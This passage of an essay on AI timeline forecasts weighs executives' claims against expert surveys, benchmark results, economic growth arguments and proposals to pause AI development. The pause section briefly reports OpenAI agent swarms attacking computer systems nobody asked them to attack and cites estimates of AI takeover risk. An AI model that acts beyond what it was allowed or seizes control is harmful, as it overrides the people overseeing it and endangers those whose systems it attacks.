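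OpenAI sells these models and needs investors to pay for the next ones, so it benefits a lot from meeting a goal on time. Meeting this one also makes the 2028 goal more believable, although the 2028 goal is a much bigger step. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions.

### Claims too broad to check

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic for money and staff, wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and perhaps of all humans by 2027 or 2028. He named no test, so if he meant some average of abilities, the forecast can't be checked. If he meant that AI would be better than any person at every kind of mental work, he was wrong, since in late 2026 METR's staff still found none of the models' designs for new evaluations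 useful.

In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so the deadline is the end of 2027. A Redwood writer worried in October 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if the prediction failed, and gave a median date of around the start of 2032 for fully automated research engineering. A year later Amodei's prediction looked less far-fetched, as the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

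### The mathematics forecast of 2054

Researchers who did not run AI companies were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow.

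The 2054 median depends partly on analysts' judgement. In AI Impacts' surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must then choose how to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. Different choices would move the median, though hardly by 28 years. A researcher with a median of 2054 may also have given a 10 per cent chance by 2027. Such a researcher was surprised by the result but had not ruled it out.

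Smaller groups did somewhat better. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5 per cent chance of success before 2030. Their question was harder to satisfy because the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof.

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has asked similar questions since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. It also includes 60 superforecasters, who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper, reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or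 substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

The experts therefore thought the event more likely than not, but did not expect it soon. If the yearly chance were constant, 60 per cent over the period would work out to about 6 per cent a year, and the event happened in roughly the first year. Even a careful forecaster should see a few events with a 6 per cent chance happen, so this one result does not discredit the panel.

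In January 2025 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Panellists who gave high chances often cited this statement, while those who gave low chances mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Hassabis had an obvious interest in making his company sound close to winning a famous prize, and OpenAI solved one of the problems first, about two months after the latest date he gave. But his estimate of when AI would solve such a problem was far more accurate than the median researcher's.

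### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmarks give a cleaner comparison because everyone can agree on the score. In a September 2025 paper, the institute had already found that both superforecasters and specialists underestimated progress on three of them: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts).

The same thing happened with LEAP. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing.

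A reader of that report pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. The jump from one to five is real, but two newly solved problems are weak evidence that experts misjudged five years of progress.

FrontierMath, a larger set of very hard mathematics problems, is stronger evidence. In LEAP's first surveys, in 2025, only 23 per cent of experts and 6 per cent of the public expected AI to have more or less mastered it by the end of 2030. By September 2026, the best score was 94 per cent, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

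Forecasts of time horizons became outdated almost as quickly. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

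The median expert also expected AI to take until 2030 to complete eight-hour tasks at the same reliability, while the median superforecaster said 2028. The time horizon has to double about 2.4 times to go from 1.5 hours to eight. At METR's original pace of seven months per doubling, it would get there around September 2027, and at four months per doubling, around February 2027. The experts' date would therefore require a marked slowdown, but the trend was speeding up when they answered.

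Some forecasters came close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey in which AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They were predicting only a year ahead, and a new model had just raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent, which showed them how quickly scores could rise.

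| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey: 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | LEAP experts: 14%; Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

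### Todd's scoring and its limits

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, scored his own forecasts alongside everyone else's in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most over the previous 18 months and that experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but "only a little". Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

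Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and he acknowledged that the other two were much too slow. He had put a 7 per cent chance on AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected little effect on growth and employment by now.

His explanation of the misses is more useful than the score. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread gains at low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, not from 10 to 12, because it doubles the score. And he had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be narrow. The Comintern had made the opposite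 mistake when it expected the step from economic crisis to revolution to be short.

The scores rest on few questions, most of them about benchmarks. Researchers choose benchmark tasks because a computer can mark them, which also makes it easy to train AI to do them. A forecaster who underestimated how quickly AI would improve on FrontierMath may still be right about how long it will take to manage a hospital ward or judge which experiment is worth running.

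The questions also cover a single period, and they are related. A general acceleration in AI raises scores on mathematics and coding together, and helps companies sell more AI. A forecaster's medians should be too low about half the time, so six unrelated medians would all be too low only 1 time in 64. Because these questions were related, six low medians from the same eighteen months of acceleration are closer to one surprise than to six. In a period when AI stalled, the same forecasters might all have predicted progress that was too fast.

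Todd's verdict on company leaders is the weakest part of his analysis. They did not answer the panel's questions, so he had to judge them on remarks in interviews and speeches, and the result depends partly on which remarks he chose. Amodei's claim about code fits the rule of six to 18 months fairly well if it applies only to Anthropic, but Musk's claim about 2025 does not fit. The rule is also based on predictions about the near future and may not work for longer ones. Todd also had an interest in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

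Even with these limits, the evidence weakens the common argument that early dates can be dismissed because the executives who gave them stood to profit. Their financial interest was a good reason to look for other evidence, but people with no such interest made larger errors in the opposite direction. In LEAP's first three surveys, people working in the AI industry gave much the same forecasts as economists and academics, so working in the industry does not by itself seem to produce early dates.

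### LEAP's median of 2050

People who think the companies' dates are too early often cite LEAP's forecast of AGI in about 2050, which came from a narrower question than when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen if it did.

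To meet the institute's standard, one commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It can cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. An AI that outdid nearly every lawyer, programmer and accountant but fell short in one other desk job would not qualify.

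The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median, on the same assumption, was 2047. Without that assumption, both dates move later. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 per cent gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which puts their overall median in the late 2050s. This is only a rough guide, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.

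The AI Futures Project's November 2026 dates for AI doing all white-collar work are decades earlier than LEAP's. LEAP's definition is stricter about cost and requires a vote, but that can't explain a gap this large. The LEAP panel also answered six months before METR reported a doubling of Anthropic's pace. The panel's record of underestimating benchmark scores is a reason to expect its dates to move earlier, but not to replace them with the AI Futures Project's, because the panel could still be right that the last few occupations will take a long time.

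The institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### The disputed scenario question

Critics found a more serious problem with a different LEAP question. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. A commenter there objected that the survey had not asked for that probability.

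Panellists were forecasting a vote share: the percentage of the panel that would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist who was sure of rapid progress but expected the panel to argue about it might have answered 60 per cent. Titotal, the physicist who had criticised the curve in AI 2027, published a longer account of the error of treating these answers as probabilities. One of the report's authors at first defended doing so, but in December 2025 the institute rewrote the sentence to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

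The AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but it avoids this fault because its answer is the probability of a majority.

Critics also complained that the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI handled about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and the survey offered no option for less progress than that. The author replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so those who expected less could still pick "slow", and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The complaint about programming now looks unconvincing, because with four years still to go, OpenAI's agents were finishing 35 per cent of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. But the slow scenario also included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and progress in programming is weak evidence of when those will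 arrive.

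## From capable AI to a changed economy

AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics and programming, but its effect on national output and employment is still small. A forecast of transformative AI therefore has to explain how more capable AI would change the economy. This step corresponds to the one from economic crisis to revolution in the Comintern's forecast.

### How growth could feed on itself

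The argument for rapid change begins with research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total intellectual work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. This makes little difference while AI's share is small. Once AI does about as much work as people, the combined total starts to grow at close to AI's rate. The paper estimates that this would bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, followed by explosive industrial growth.

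AI research can keep speeding itself up only if each round of improvements makes the next one come sooner. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses this as a rate of return. Suppose AI companies double all the research they have ever done on making AI cheaper to run. If the same computers can then run more than twice as many automated researchers, the next doubling will take less time. If they can run less than twice as many, it will take longer. Greater ability is not enough, because an AI that can do more kinds of research but costs just as much to run adds no extra workers.

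In some economists' models, the same feedback operates across the whole economy. Normally a country that keeps building machines runs short of people to operate them. If AI can do the work of both factories and laboratories, extra output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output and more ideas, and the growth rate keeps rising. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and cites an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu. They put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 per cent, provided that someone develops AI able to replace human labour broadly.

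AI's effect on economic growth depends heavily on whether it can do all the essential work or only most of it. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work in an economy at almost no cost, and people still have to do the other tenth. If every worker moves into the remaining jobs, the economy can produce ten times as much as before, but then growth stops until AI can do more. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones calls the tasks AI can't do "weak links". It also describes a model in which fast enough automation can produce runaway growth despite such bottlenecks. Even if growth stopped after a tenfold rise in output, reaching that level in ten years would mean growth of about 26 per cent a year, far faster than any large economy has grown for a decade.

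### Why adoption could take decades

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider AI important, comparing it mainly to electricity, but they expect its largest effects to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages. Invention produces better AI methods, and innovation turns the methods into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products. In the last stage, diffusion, the benefits spread through society, which may first have to change its organisations, habits and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in AI methods does not bring a sudden change in the economy.

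With electricity, the delay lasted nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and learned new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers.

Safety also causes delays. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do only after suspecting sepsis. Errors like this are hard to find without slow trials in real hospitals. Self-driving cars faced a similar delay. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they could not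 safely learn by trial and error on the road.

Organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, which AI may have to learn separately in each industry or even each firm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that as AI makes some kinds of work cheap, people will move to work it cannot yet do. They say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. If so, evidence that AI companies are speeding up their own research does not refute it.

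### How each side answers the other

People who expect rapid change reply that electricity is a poor comparison because a sufficiently capable AI could redesign a factory, which an electric motor could not. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually have the full range of human abilities. Theahura sees no reason why AI could not learn any job, including managing other AIs, since companies can pay people to record themselves at work and then train AI on the recordings. The comparison with Germany is weak here because the Depression left the communists less able to carry out a revolution, whereas more capable AI may help firms to adopt it.

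This is a good answer to the problem of unwritten knowledge, but it doesn't remove every delay. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, however capable the people or machines running it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also cite clinical trials as a bottleneck, but they ask whether computer simulations and new rules could make drug testing faster. That is sensible, but if the delay depends on rules, a forecast of "decades" is partly a forecast of what governments will do.

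The two sides also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. But they also noted that use rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, so some barriers to adoption evidently disappear when a company improves its product.

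AI that improves itself is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They barely discussed it in the original essay, and in a note to the September 2025 article they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026) was describing their framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as self-improving AI. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The forecast has become more conditional, so observers need a way to tell whether the condition has been met. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the first papers the agents produced. That result is compatible with METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, because METR's finding concerned well-specified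 tasks.

Some forecasters think that AI could change the world before most firms have adopted it. In AI 2027, the decisive events happen inside one AI company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects growth of about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). If he is right, ordinary economic figures are no reassurance, but nobody can use them to test his view either. Testing it requires other evidence, such as how AI systems behave and whether their developers can control them.

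### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues' survey is especially useful because it separates forecasts of AI's capabilities from forecasts of their economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's, then forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario.

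The economists gave moderate progress a 47 per cent chance. In that scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an expert five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. They gave a 14 per cent chance to rapid progress, in which AI cuts years of research to months and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human. Even so, the median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, a little above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2 per cent.

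The table compares the economists' answers with estimates that Karger and colleagues and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* collected from other sources. Daron Acemoglu is a Nobel laureate at MIT, Anton Korinek is an economist who studies AI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher.

| Forecaster | Economic growth | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.12 percentage points a year extra, for ten years | AI profitably takes over few tasks |
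| Economists in the survey | 2.5% a year | The AI progress they actually expect |
| Economists in the survey | 3.5% a year by 2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Korinek | 18% a year | AI can replace human labour |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year or more | An intelligence explosion this decade |

At 3.5 per cent a year an economy doubles in about 20 years, and at 30 per cent it doubles in less than three. Aschenbrenner and the surveyed economists therefore disagree widely even when they imagine similar AI. Karger and colleagues similarly found that their experts disagreed more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it would arrive, and better benchmark scores will not settle the disagreement about effects.

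The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is probably too low. On their figures, robots and AI researchers would match or beat people at most work from 2030, yet 20 years later the economy would be only 25 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. Some economists argued that no developed country had sustained double-digit growth, which is weak evidence about a technology that has no precedent. Their better reasons included the decades it took to benefit from earlier technologies and the time needed to build power stations and factories. Their 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress was wide, from 1 to 7 per cent, but even the top is far below Korinek's figure.

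The median economist expected a large effect on work in the rapid scenario. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2050. AI would account for about half of the fall, or roughly ten million jobs.

### What AI has added to American output

Most of AI's measurable effect on the economy so far comes from spending on AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the American economy with and without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. But imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of this, and imports do not add to American output. Furman estimated that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

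The rise in the stock market that accompanied the boom encouraged more spending. Together, the boom and the stock market gains had raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. The GDP figure is a one-time increase in the size of the economy, not an increase in its annual growth rate. Furman warned that these estimates came from a single model. On his assumptions, if the boom and the stock market gains both disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year.

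Furman's estimate left out any gains from using AI, which he called "debatable and not large", so it is weak evidence for either side. Building the data centres would have raised GDP during construction even if they had later turned out to be useless.

The spending shows what investors expect. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were likely to invest about twice as much in 2026. They calculated that investment on this scale makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. The firms risk bankruptcy if their profits do not grow to match, so they have a strong reason to think carefully, but investors have lost fortunes before on forecasts they sincerely believed.

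### Productivity and jobs

Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity across the economy. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve, mostly in June, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They concluded that the effect was small so far and that most of the recent rise in productivity growth had begun before generative AI spread, but they thought large and lasting effects were likely. In March, the economist Alex Imas had seen signs of gains from AI in newly revised national data (aleximas, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

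A Stanford expert went further in February, saying that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The idea comes from the productivity J-curve, the theory that firms first spend time and money on reorganising, which can make them look less productive, and see the benefits later. The theory is plausible and fits the history of electricity. But weak and strong productivity figures can both seem to support it, much as boom and slump both seemed to support the Comintern's forecast, so anyone who relies on it should say when they expect productivity to rise.

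How much people use AI at work limits its effect on the economy. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census data showing that about 18 per cent of American firms used AI at the end of 2025. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries at about the same time put the share of firms at 69 per cent (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*). The surveys covered different firms, and neither percentage measures how much work AI does. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption in the United States as widespread but shallow, and reports that executives perceived larger gains than their firms' figures showed.

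Todd gives a more useful figure. AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited an estimate that AI assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours in August 2024, with an assumed productivity gain of about a quarter in those hours. On the same assumption, 5.7 per cent would raise total productivity by about 1.4 per cent, spread over several years. That gain would be valuable but hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the data.

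The evidence on jobs is also mixed. An American study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, described by Karger and colleagues, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether a firm had adopted AI. If AI were replacing these workers, the firms that used it should have cut the most jobs. AI may still have caused part of the American decline, but the Danish result is a good reason to look for other causes.

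### What would favour each side

In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) published a guide to distinguishing growth driven by AI investment from a real economic transformation. The Fed noted that financial markets react strongly to AI news, while output and employment figures have changed little. Productivity gains across many industries would close this gap and support the case for rapid change. A fall in share prices would also close it but would be harder to interpret, since AI could be very useful even if competition keeps profits low.

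The observations in the table would be more informative. The prediction about forecasting is Narayanan and Kapoor's own, and the rest are suggestions based on the arguments above.

| Area | Would favour rapid change | Would favour slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | American GDP grows by more than 7% a year for two years, without a recession just before | Growth stays at 2–3% for several years after AI reaches the survey's rapid scenario |
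| Firms | New firms run largely by AI quickly take customers from established ones | Established firms keep their customers and use AI mainly to assist staff |
| Medicine | Regulators accept simulated evidence, and new drugs reach patients much sooner | AI finds more possible drugs, but trials take as long as before |
| Research | AI agents produce original work that experts accept, with little human direction | Agents remain strong mainly where a computer can check the answer |
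| Forecasting | AI clearly beats trained teams of people at predicting political events | Trained teams with simple tools keep up |

The row on growth tests conditional forecasts, so growth of 2.5 per cent in 2030 would not show which forecast was right if AI had stalled by then. People who expect explosive growth need to say how many years of ordinary growth, once AI can do most work, would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor need to say how many years of rapid growth would change theirs. When forecasters working on AI 2027 asked them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor declined, but said that 2027 would look much like 2025.

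Software should provide the earliest evidence of how quickly capable AI can raise output, because AI is better at programming than at most other work, programmers are keen to use it, and most programs do not need years of safety trials. If software companies soon produce far more useful software with the same staff, that will show that AI can raise output quickly where barriers are low, though hospitals and building sites could still take much longer. If AI writes nearly all their code and they still do not produce far more, it will be hard to argue that the rest of the economy is about to change faster.

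## Choosing what to do when the date is uncertain

Evidence from the software industry may settle part of the argument about how fast AI will change the economy, but AI companies, governments and charities have to make decisions before that evidence arrives. In late 2026 the largest of these is whether to slow AI development, and by how much.

### The call for a pause

In November, when Lifland and colleagues moved their dates to 2027, they also called for AI companies to pause or at least slow down substantially. Ideally, the pause would cover the whole industry and be followed by an international agreement. They did not think companies were on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, that is, to make it reliably do what its developers intend. If a misaligned one built its own successors, they wrote, people would be in "an extremely bad position". They also thought China would probably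 be able to steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the model itself.

This call depends less on the new dates than it seems to. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the AI Futures Project had already proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 in July, when the group's forecast dates were later. A lower chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would make a pause less urgent, but it would not mean that anyone knew how to control such a system.

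In December 2026, Lifland proposed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research under this plan, but as slowly as they can without losing the race. The plan includes a condition for ending the pause, which many calls for a pause lack.

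Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has a narrower proposal. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a system halfway through an intelligence explosion, and American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, and following his advice would cost OpenAI a good deal.

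### Anthropic's six-week delay

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had argued in September for slower AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the internet. He thought companies could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" and they used it to work on alignment.

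On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

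Lifland estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The estimate is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic has delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods and use them when the run begins.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much a wait would delay superintelligence, and Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

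| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | |

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they do not confirm each other. That model had also badly underestimated the recent speed-up. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a large factor for a 60-day wait to provide the year or two that Amodei wanted.

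The estimate of two or three days also covers only one benefit of the delay. Anthropic said it had delayed the run mainly to improve security and alignment, and if six weeks of work stops someone from stealing the model, the delay will have been worth far more than two or three days. Outsiders have little way of knowing how much it was worth. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a lot to give up if the delay were only for show.

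Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can make its risks very small. Lifland doubts that companies can do this. He thinks learning to align superintelligence will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so one country cannot slow down enough by itself.

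The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 when the only sensible thing was to stop. After the 14-day promise, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changed the 50 to 85. The comparison makes a good point about uncertainty, since a driver who does not know where the edge is has more reason to brake than one who knows it is ten miles off. But it leaves out the other drivers, who are Amodei's main worry, so it cannot show whether they would stop too.

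### The case for acting on an early date

Christiano also put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Although he thinks a takeover next year is unlikely, he wants companies to stop work on their algorithms "right now". People similarly buy fire insurance for houses they expect to remain standing. The case for precaution is stronger with AI, because nobody could rebuild after losing control to a hostile superintelligence.

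In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year. The mayor would not be justified in carrying on as if the volcano will stay quiet just because the experts also find that credible. Ord adds that waiting for certainty is a poor choice, because the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events are under way, when governments will have time only for hurried and clumsy responses.

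Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred, but he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he could not rule it out within nine months. He wants governments to give early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if transformative AI came early.

Late preparation can be worth almost nothing. If a government starts drafting rules for inspecting data centres after a company has automated its research, the rules may come into force when there is no longer anything useful to inspect. Rules that are ready five years early cost some money and need revising, but that is a much smaller loss.

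Preparation can also come too early to be useful. Amodei thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of that time could not deceive anyone very well or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research but less convincing for security and diplomacy. A treaty with China might take years to negotiate, and diplomats could have started in 2023 without waiting for better models.

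### False alarms and slow work

The most common objection to acting on early dates is that people stop listening after a false alarm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been misled when AI 2027 moved its dates later. This matters because Krishnan is one of the people such forecasts are supposed to persuade.

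But Krishnan complained before 2027 had begun, so the AI Futures Project lost credit for revising its forecast, as forecasters should. If officials treat every revision as an admission of error, forecasters will learn to keep quiet about their doubts, much as delegates to the Comintern did. The forecast's title was partly to blame because it gave a single year. Ord notes that academics may hope readers will take a named year as a median, but most people take it as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened.

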